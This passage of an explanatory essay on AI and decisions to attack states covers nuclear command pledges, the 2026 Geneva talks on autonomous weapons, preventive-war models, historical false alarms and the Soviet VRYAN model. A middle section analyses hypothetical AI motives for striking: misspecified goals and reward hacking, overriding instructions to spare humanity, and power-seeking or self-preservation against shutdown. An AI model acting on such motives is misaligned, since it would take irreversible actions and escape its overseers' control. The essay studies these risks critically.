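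Governments could interpret "in some form" differently. One might require a person to approve each launch, while another might only require a person to switch on an automatic system before a war. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or means of accountability. He wants the nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment and to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations. He also proposes technical "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI actions that would lead to nuclear escalation.

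These pledges are still useful because a leader who broke one openly would face some diplomatic consequences, and officers can cite one when they object to a new system. But none gives another state a legal remedy, and an outside inspector would struggle to tell whether a launch system needs a human, since a small software change could remove that need overnight.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

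Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference, which ran from 16 to 21 November, was the last real chance to start negotiations before that deadline.

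Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states negotiate rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries backed legally binding rules within a short time, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Before the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, as reported by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. A less specific proposal had drawn more support in October, when 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding.

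The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, some of them because they considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. It lists China and Ukraine among those that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one.

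The American and Russian delegations had already weakened a draft in September. Adevărul reports that, over about 15 hours of talks, they got a requirement removed that a person verify AI-identified military targets before an attack. A requirement that the systems work predictably and safely was also removed.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the November dispute over wording in detail, from the viewpoint of a treaty advocate. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday the key passages were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. The majority then offered a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft proposed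 to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

Accounts differ on the American role in this. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate delay but said the American delegation was looking for a statement everyone could accept. The United States had also suggested spending five years on the mandate. A Human Rights Watch adviser dismissed that suggestion, pointing out that states have agreed whole treaties in 15 months.

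States now have two years to "elaborate" an instrument. According to Anews, a group of government experts will draft it and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate one. Since the experts and the next conference also work by consensus, Russia or the United States can also block a binding outcome in 2028.

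Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Those treaties bind only the countries that joined, and Russia, China and the United States joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also fail to bind the militaries most able to build a machine that could attack a state.

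Even a strong treaty would cover only some of the ways a strike could happen. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control would rule out many delegated strikes, but it would not prohibit a president from ordering bombers to take off on the recommendation of a decision-support system.

### The British debate

British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO members were having similar debates. Cole and Wilkinson report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that the new British defence investment plan assigns more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. They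 want mandatory testing and more openness about how the military uses the technology.

Dropping the rule would let a British drone choose its targets, but it wouldn't let a machine decide whether to go to war. In Britain the prime minister and cabinet decide whether to use force, and by convention Parliament often votes beforehand, though no general law requires it. The official's argument applies to a fight already under way, where an enemy that does without human approval has a real advantage if Russian jamming cuts the link to a British drone. It gives Britain no reason to let software decide whether to attack Russia in the first place.

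### Why a government might delegate anyway

Speed is one argument for letting a machine order a launch. A Russian land-based missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take 15 minutes or less. After detection and assessment, a president might have only a few minutes to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them. Software could respond in seconds. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 applies the same reasoning to combat generally, suggesting that the pace of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV.

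The same document warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A fast response to an attack also gives people less time to discover that the alarm was false. Nuclear states can respond more slowly if they keep some weapons where an enemy cannot destroy them. Submarines at sea, for example, can wait hours or days for an order. A government with enough of them loses little by giving a president time to think. Kimball recommends abandoning plans for prompt nuclear retaliation.

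**Fear of decapitation.** Decapitation is an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. A government that fears it may give a person or a machine permission to act without its leaders. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower secretly approved instructions that let certain senior commanders respond to an attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or no means to reach him.

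In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned the new president that a commander who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. The rules were also crude. By the late 1960s, the plan for an attack in which the president died or disappeared called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked, perhaps by accident. President Johnson approved changes to the plan in October 1968. The officials who wrote it had to decide years beforehand what to do in a war nobody had seen, and the programmers of an automatic system would have the same difficulty.

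The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. It then used sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether communications with the leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and communications had failed, authority to launch passed to a small group of officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

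Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but according to Hoffman the leadership did not adopt it. Perimeter is therefore evidence that a state will automate the transfer of authority, but it does not show that a state will automate the decision to fire. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still in service, though its current design is secret. Yarynich thought it made war less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

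His argument depends on the sensors and communications checks still working after years on standby, and on the officers being right about what had happened above them. Governments can also arrange retaliation without sensors. Each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, for them to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government. Eisenhower's instructions, Perimeter and the British letters were all mainly meant for a country already under attack, so none of them is a precedent for letting a machine attack a state because that state might become dangerous.

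A threat to use nuclear weapons can be hard to believe, because a country that carries it out might be destroyed in return. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can make such a threat more believable by giving up some control over what happens next. An automatic launch system is an extreme way to do that. If an invasion would trigger the missiles automatically, the invader can't hope that the defender's leaders will decide not to launch.

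Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop* (2025). They registered their hypotheses, then ran survey experiments with one sample of British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and makes a nuclear threat. The experiments compared an automated threat with an ambiguous one and with an explicit threat that left the launch to humans. Automated threats could make respondents find the danger more credible and be more willing to back down. The result is more interesting than one from the public alone because some members of Parliament might one day advise on a real crisis.

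The participants in the experiments, however, were in no danger and had been told what kind of system Russia had. A real government would have to work out whether the threat was automatic. Russia could claim to have removed its officers from the process while secretly keeping a way to cancel the launch, and Britain would have no safe way to find out. Conversely, Perimeter could not make Soviet threats more credible to people in Washington who did not know it existed.

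Schwartz and Horowitz themselves regard automated launch as extremely dangerous. The threat is believable only if leaders cannot easily cancel the launch, but that would also stop them from correcting a mistake. The threat also needs a clear trigger. Russia might tell Britain that missiles will launch if British troops cross a particular border, and Britain can then keep its troops away. If the trigger is a machine's judgement that Britain has become dangerous, the British government cannot know what to avoid, and it may decide that its best chance is to destroy the machine first.

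## Why might an AI system choose to strike a state?

A system that follows a fixed firing rule needs no motive to strike, but motives become relevant when a system can choose between striking, warning and waiting. Here, such a system has a goal if its outputs steer towards the same result in many different situations, and it believes something if it chooses as though that thing is likely.

At least four motives could lead a system to choose a strike.

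| Motive | What the system aims at | Planning it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting its own state | The goal people assigned, correctly understood | Forecasts of a rival's power over years |
| A badly specified goal | A score or instruction that does not match what people wanted | Possibly very little |
| Sparing humanity a greater harm | The welfare of people in general, placed above its instructions | A comparison between a war and a catastrophe that has not happened |
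| Keeping the means to act | Almost any lasting goal | Recognition that someone may take away its computers or authority, and a plan to prevent it |

The evidence for these motives is mostly argument, along with a well-developed theory of why human governments go to war.

### Protecting its own state

A system could understand its instructions perfectly and still recommend war if a government in the same position would have a rational case for it. Such cases are rarer than they seem, because fighting destroys part of what the two sides want. Suppose two states dispute a territory, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20% of the territory's value. Fighting would give each state an expected 40% of the original value (0.5 × 0.8), while splitting the territory in half would give each 50%.

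In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why states don't always reach such a deal. Sometimes they fail because each side has information the other lacks. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country about a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by explaining its plan of attack, because that would have spoiled the plan.

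A deal can also fail when both sides know everything relevant. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has the advantage. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several kinds of war to this mechanism. In his models, fighting breaks out when power shifts quickly and by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace.

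The following two-period example simplifies both authors' models. It also swaps Fearon's labels, since his A is the rising side.

Two states, A and B, dispute a good that is worth 1 in each period. If they fight, the winner takes the good for all the remaining periods. A wins a war with probability p1 now and p2 later, B makes the offers, and war itself costs nothing. If A attacks now, it can expect 2 × p1. If A waits, B will offer it only p2 in the second period, because A could expect no more than that from fighting then. In the first period B can offer at most the whole good, which is worth 1. The best peace A can hope for is therefore worth 1 + p2, and A attacks if

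2 × p1 > 1 + p2.

With p1 = 0.8, war is worth 1.6 to A. If A expects its chance of winning to fall to p2 = 0.3, the best possible peace is worth 1.3, so A attacks. If it expects p2 = 0.7, peace can be worth up to 1.7, and B can satisfy A by offering at least 0.9 of the good in the first period. A attacks if it expects p2 to be below 0.6. A system that forecast 0.3 when the true figure was 0.7 would therefore recommend a war it would have rejected with the correct forecast.

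Real wars are costly, and rivalries last longer than two periods. In Powell's version of the preventive war model, the dispute continues indefinitely and war destroys a fraction d of the good. If both sides value the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when

Δ × (1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning. Suppose war destroys 20% of the good. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is more than 0.2, so the state attacks. A fall to 0.7 gives only 0.08, and it keeps the peace. The same forecasting error still decides between war and peace. But if war would destroy half the good or more, no fall is large enough to justify an attack. A system that counted the damage properly would therefore have a much weaker case for striking a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

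In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, which may not involve an invasion. So an AI system told to prevent the conquest of its country would have less reason to attack a rising rival than one told to protect its country's influence.

The historical evidence for the theory is suggestive. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself is more cautious about 1914, concluding that the preventive motive made German leaders more willing to risk a war but probably did not cause one by itself. In his account, they feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and no Russian promise could have reassured them. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

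A rival's growing power could come from AI itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the first country to build it could then ignore every treaty, rivals would have little reason to trust its earlier promises and might attack to stop the project. The essay adds that satellites can find tanks and data centres but cannot show what software they are running.

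Secrecy may matter more than growing power alone. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a state often becomes stronger because it decides to arm, and that the threat of an attack can deter it from arming if rivals can see what it is doing. The risk of an attack is greatest when rivals cannot tell whether a state is arming. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over suspected weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

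More accurate forecasts would prevent some mistaken wars but could make others more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted. He also describes how war can start without a shift in power, because a state that must pay for a large army forever to deter a rival may find even a costly war cheaper. A system that adds up defence budgets over a century might reach that conclusion sooner than a government thinking about the next election.

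The case for a pre-emptive strike depends on the advantage of attacking first. In Fearon's model, no peaceful bargain is stable if that advantage exceeds the two sides' combined losses from war. Suppose a state wins 60% of the time if it attacks first and 35% if it waits, and each side's losses from war equal a tenth of the value of the disputed good. The advantage is 0.25 and the combined loss is 0.2, so both sides would be tempted to attack despite any agreement. Software that could disable many launchers within seconds might create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way, and finds that they did not even in July 1914. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

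A single strike may settle very little, whereas these models assume that a war settles the dispute because the winner keeps the good. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and more determined weapons programme. An AI system that treated a successful raid as a victory would have badly misjudged that case.

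A rising state can also make an attack less attractive by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon mentions the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. AI might eventually help make promises credible as well. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* discusses tools for inspecting the inside of an AI system, which could let one system prove its commitments to another. But armies would probably be reluctant to let a rival inspect their software, and a government could replace the system the day after the inspection.

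### A badly specified goal

Developers train many systems by rewarding them with a score. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, describes two ways this can go wrong. The score may not match what the developers want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Or the system may learn a goal that fits the score during training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a game character to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the character often ignored it and ran to the end.

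A reasonable instruction could lead an AI system to strike first. A commander might tell it to minimise the number of enemy missiles that hit the country over the next ten years. Destroying a neighbour's launchers in peacetime could serve that instruction, though the commander is unlikely to have wanted a war. It also matters whether the system is told to protect the country or its government. Powell shows that a ruling faction may prefer war to a settlement that is better for the country, if victory would improve its chances of staying in power. A system told to keep the government secure could favour war for the same reason.

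Training in simulated wars adds another danger. If the score counts territory and lost equipment but not civilian deaths, the system loses no points for burning a city. It may then learn to act as though war destroyed very little. In Powell's condition, d would be close to zero, so almost any expected decline would justify an attack, and the destruction war causes would not deter the system.

An AI system would need less planning to act on this motive than on the others, since the boat program had no understanding of racing and still found a strategy its makers did not want. But the error would have to go unnoticed in testing. Officers would quickly notice if software recommended bombing a neighbour in every exercise, but they would be less likely to notice an error that appeared only in an unusual crisis. Similarly, nobody could have seen the game character's mistake while the coin stayed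 at the end of the level.

Language models have some advantage over programs trained only to maximize a score. They have learned from a great deal of human writing, so they can often infer that someone who asks them to reduce missile attacks does not want them to start a war. Researchers have used simulations to test whether the models act on that understanding in a crisis.

### Sparing humanity a greater harm

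A system might also attack a state because it judged that this would prevent something worse. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar argument about war in the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs. He argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy, because he feared that a later war between two nuclear powers would be far worse. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, but it and the United States never fought the nuclear war he expected.

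The best-known version involving AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that humanity will soon be able to build an AI that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. The first developers might be careful, but others would follow, and eventually one of them would be careless. Yudkowsky doubts that weak measures can stop them all. He concludes that the careful developers would have to use their AI for a "pivotal act", a single action strong enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he offers this as a stand-in for some other act, not as a plan.

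In Yudkowsky's argument, people choose the act, the AI carries it out, and the target is computer hardware, which is quite different from an AI attacking a state on its own judgement. But governments would probably treat the destruction of their data centres as an attack, and a system could in principle apply the same reasoning without human approval. In a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky also called for an international ban on the largest AI training projects and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

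In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. If a small group could destroy a city with simple equipment, for example, ordinary policing would eventually fail to stop an attack. Bostrom argues that stopping such attacks might require "preventive policing", with surveillance close enough to stop almost anyone before they act, and that preventing similar dangers from states might require much stronger global governance. He acknowledges that such powers could support a tyranny. He doesn't propose attacking states that refuse surveillance, but an AI system that accepted his argument and overlooked his caution might consider it.

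The argument for a strike can look overwhelming because the harm it would prevent is so large. Suppose a strike would kill a million people and reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 80 million lives on average, so the strike appears to save 80 times as many people as it kills. If the true reduction were a hundredth of a percentage point, the strike would save only 800,000 lives on average, fewer than it killed. Nobody can measure the chance of extinction precisely enough to distinguish these cases. The strike might also start a nuclear war, which the calculation doesn't include.

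A mistaken strike becomes more likely when several systems can each launch one alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg point out that if any member of a group can take a harmful step alone, the member who most overestimates its benefits will probably take it. If ten systems each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly favouring a strike, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will favour it. Copies of the same model would probably make the same mistake, so their combined risk would be closer to the 5% risk of a single system.

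Other critics reject the idea of a pivotal act. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that a laboratory that plans to shut down everyone else's AI by force gives its rivals reason to distrust it and race against it. He would rather see governments and companies create enforceable limits together. Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and for the American government, replied to Yudkowsky the same year that no single act has to be decisive. In his view, well-behaved AI could gradually reduce the danger by helping with safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly.

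These replies don't settle what to do if one reckless project really is months from disaster and nobody will stop it. Even that wouldn't by itself justify letting a machine decide. A system with good evidence of such a project could show that evidence to people, who could look for errors and for options short of war. To justify acting alone, the system would have to be confident both that the danger was real and that nobody it could have warned would have stopped the project.

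### Keeping the means to pursue a goal

A system that designs medicines and one that defends a border both need electricity, computers and permission to act. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Specialists call this instrumental convergence. The argument applies even if the system doesn't value power for its own sake.

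In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep more options open, and being switched off usually leaves very few. But the theorem describes perfect strategies for goals chosen without regard for what people want, whereas developers choose training methods to produce particular behaviour.

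The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a weaker conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that keep its desires intact, give it more choices later and leave less to chance, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. The tendency to leave less to chance is a reason to avoid war, since the outcome of a war is hard to predict.

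Goldstein applies the theory of preventive war to this motive. He imagines AI systems with goals that conflict with people's, the ability to plan around people's decisions, and roughly as much power as humanity. Because AI keeps improving, people would be losing relative power and might attack while they still could. The systems could foresee this and strike first. A compromise over whether the systems could improve themselves would be difficult, since even a limited right to do so would shift power towards them. Goldstein limits the argument to a middle range of capability, because much weaker systems would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have almost no need to bargain with people.

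The argument also doesn't explain why a system would attack a foreign state, which is a separate problem from striking people to avoid shutdown. The government most able to disconnect a military AI is usually the one that owns it. A foreign state becomes a likely target mainly if it is about to destroy the system's data centres or take over the country that runs them, and then the system's interests largely match its own government's.

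### Reasons to choose something other than war

War destroys things that are useful for most goals. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war there could leave an AI system without replacement chips for years. It would also disrupt trade and electricity supplies. This is a good reason to expect a careful planner to avoid large wars, but a system that needs only a few well-protected data centres has less to lose than a country with cities. Goldstein notes that AI systems might place little value on territory, and that biological and chemical weapons might not harm them.

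An AI may also have less drastic options than a strike. Around 2009 and 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. A capable AI could attempt similar sabotage, or try to persuade a rival's leaders to change course. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage dangerous AI projects by cyberattack and to consider bombing data centres if that fails. But sabotage may only postpone a strike. Israel and the United States both bombed Natanz in June 2025.

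Systems also depend on people for power and repair. According to The Sociable, researchers at the American think tank RAND concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need that aim, access to key physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to operate without human maintainers. A strike on one state would require less, because the technicians who keep the system running might be thousands of kilometres away and unharmed, unless the other state retaliated against the power stations that supply it.

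Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI beyond human control would not need to hurry, since people would probably never regain control of it. It could presumably wait until robots did the maintenance. But a system that can wait has little reason to start a war while it still needs people. It would have a preventive motive only if it expected its position to weaken, for example because its developers were about to finish a better way to control it.

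Developers can also train systems to defer to people, either by rewarding a model for accepting correction and for asking before it takes a drastic step, or by training it to follow written principles. The LessWrong essay suggests that an AI unwilling to help its own country disempower others would make that country's promises more believable. But governments may not want this kind of reluctance, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

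Deference would help most against a system that placed its own survival, or its own view of humanity's interests, above its instructions. It would do little about a system that correctly followed an order to protect its state. If a government told an obedient system to strike any rival whose power was growing too quickly, the system would do so, and a bad forecast of the rival's growth would be enough to start a war.

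## How well could a machine tell that a state is dangerous?

Calling a state dangerous can mean that it has begun an attack or that it intends to. A satellite can detect the heat of a rocket motor, and a radar can track the missile a few minutes later, so sensors can provide strong evidence that an attack has begun. Sensors can't measure intentions, and a rival's leaders may keep their plans secret or may not have made any.

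A correctly detected missile launch can still be mistaken for an attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes a case from March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands to train its troops. American sensors detected them, and the projection of where one missile might land was unusual, so duty officers called in their seniors.

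### Why there is so little to learn from

A program can learn what a launch looks like because countries test missiles and send up satellites every year. Wars are much rarer. The Correlates of War project, a data set that many political scientists use, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and most of them began before anyone had a satellite or a nuclear weapon. No two states have exchanged nuclear strikes, so a program meant to recognise an approaching nuclear war has no real examples to train on. Simulated wars can provide examples, but a program trained on them learns how the simulations' designers think states behave.

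The peaceful years are hard to use too, because a state that planned an attack and called it off looks much like one that never planned anything, and its archives may stay closed for decades. A bank finds out within a few years whether a borrower has repaid a loan and can correct its software, but a government that bombs a neighbour to prevent a future attack may never find out whether the attack would have come. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal International Security, argues that machine learning makes prediction easier but makes good data and clear human judgement more valuable. Both are scarce when the task is to predict whether a state will attack.

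### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of other days. The table shows rounded figures for a million such days.

| | Days with an attack | Other days | Share with a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
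| All days | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| One alarm | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Alarms from two independent detectors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two alarms, where one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both detectors | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Two alarms, where the second detector only repeats the first | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

A second alarm adds a lot of evidence if the detectors are independent, but none if a single fault sets off both. Even if only a tenth of false alarms have a common cause, when both alarms go off, they are still wrong about half the time.

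The result also depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack. The figure of one in 10,000 a day is only a placeholder. It implies an attack about every 27 years, which looks too high for nuclear war. If the daily chance is one in a million, a single alarm means a real attack about 0.1% of the time. If it is one in a hundred, as someone might estimate during a severe crisis, a single alarm from the same detector means a real attack 91% of the time. A government needs an estimate of how likely the rival is to attack before it can interpret the alarm, and the detector cannot provide that estimate.

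Hart and Goldwater's figures show how often people had to interpret signals from a real system. In the 18 months to June 1980, American duty officers held 147 conferences about signals that might have been a threat to North America, roughly two a week, on top of 3,703 routine ones. Four signals led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to the final kind of conference, which brings in the president. Four in 18 months is a rate of about 0.7% a day, seven times the false alarm rate in the table. With the other assumptions unchanged, only about 1.3% of such conferences would concern a real attack.

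### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

One of the four conferences concerned the Soviet training launch, and another concerned a falling rocket body that a radar in Oregon had misidentified as a missile launched from a submarine. The other two concerned faults in the computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to a later summary by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Attack-simulation software that NORAD was using to test its computers had got into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.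 The same false attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president.

The screens matched because they had the same source. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers discovered the mistake by reviewing the raw satellite data and checking with the radar stations, neither of which showed an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that low tension between the two countries made people sceptical from the start.

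The alarm of 3 June 1980 was less convincing. At 2:26 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and soon afterwards 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screens showed nothing, because their data came by another route.

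The cause was apparently a 46-cent chip in a communications device. To test its links, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message reporting zero missiles, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Officers doubted the warning within minutes because no satellite or radar had detected a launch, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and they differed between command posts. Engineers installed a software fix, but it failed to catch the same fault on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

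One of these alarms nearly reached the president. William Odom, a military assistant, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that about 250 missiles were coming, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, dated this to November 1979 in his memoirs, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of the June alarm fits the later date, as does a note from that day in which Odom called the conference he had monitored "eerie".

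Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because trained people had evaluated the data at every step. But the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the same alarm during a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis could have led nervous officials to launch bombers, or worse. False alarms can also make people complacent. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let them lead anyone to ignore a real attack.

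### Petrov's alarm

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov dismissed a Soviet warning of five American missiles. He had less information to judge it by than the Americans had in 1980. According to Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, the satellite system gave the warning a high reliability rating. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because missiles from the United States would still have been below their horizon. Tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov later said he had not been certain the alarm was false.

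His reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles can be added to the calculation above. If one real attack in a hundred began with so few missiles, and half of all false alarms showed that few, the chance that the alarm was real would fall from 9% to about 0.2%. A programmer could have written the same reasoning into the software, but only by thinking of it beforehand. The reasoning could also have been wrong, because an attacker who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond might have started with just a few missiles.

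### RYAN, a computer model of danger

The Soviet Union also tried to calculate the danger of an attack before any missile was launched. In 1981, under a programme called RYAN, its intelligence services went on alert for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Some Western observers dismissed the alert as propaganda, but a study by the CIA (1997) judged real fear a better explanation.

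The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, built a computer model to judge whether a state was dangerous, which American documents call VRYAN. The fullest public description is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified American review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model contained about 40,000 weighted items of data, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees kept the data up to date, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

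The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | Meaning to the KGB |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB would report that it could not guarantee Soviet security |

The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, reportedly received results once a month. A partly censored passage of the review mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score, and could not tell how much the model influenced the leaders' thinking.

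VRYAN measured relative power, and the KGB assumed that a sufficiently superior United States might attack. A failed Soviet harvest could therefore lower the score even if American intentions had not changed. The model may have been right about Soviet weakness. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. That was a reason to protect the missiles better, but it was not evidence that the United States meant to attack them. A modern system that scored a rival's growing power, the central quantity in preventive-war theory, could also mistake power for intent, even with far better data.

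Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Their reports then seemed to justify Moscow's requests for more. An AI system given such reports could not easily tell that its own side's requests had made them alarming.

### Would a person catch the mistake?

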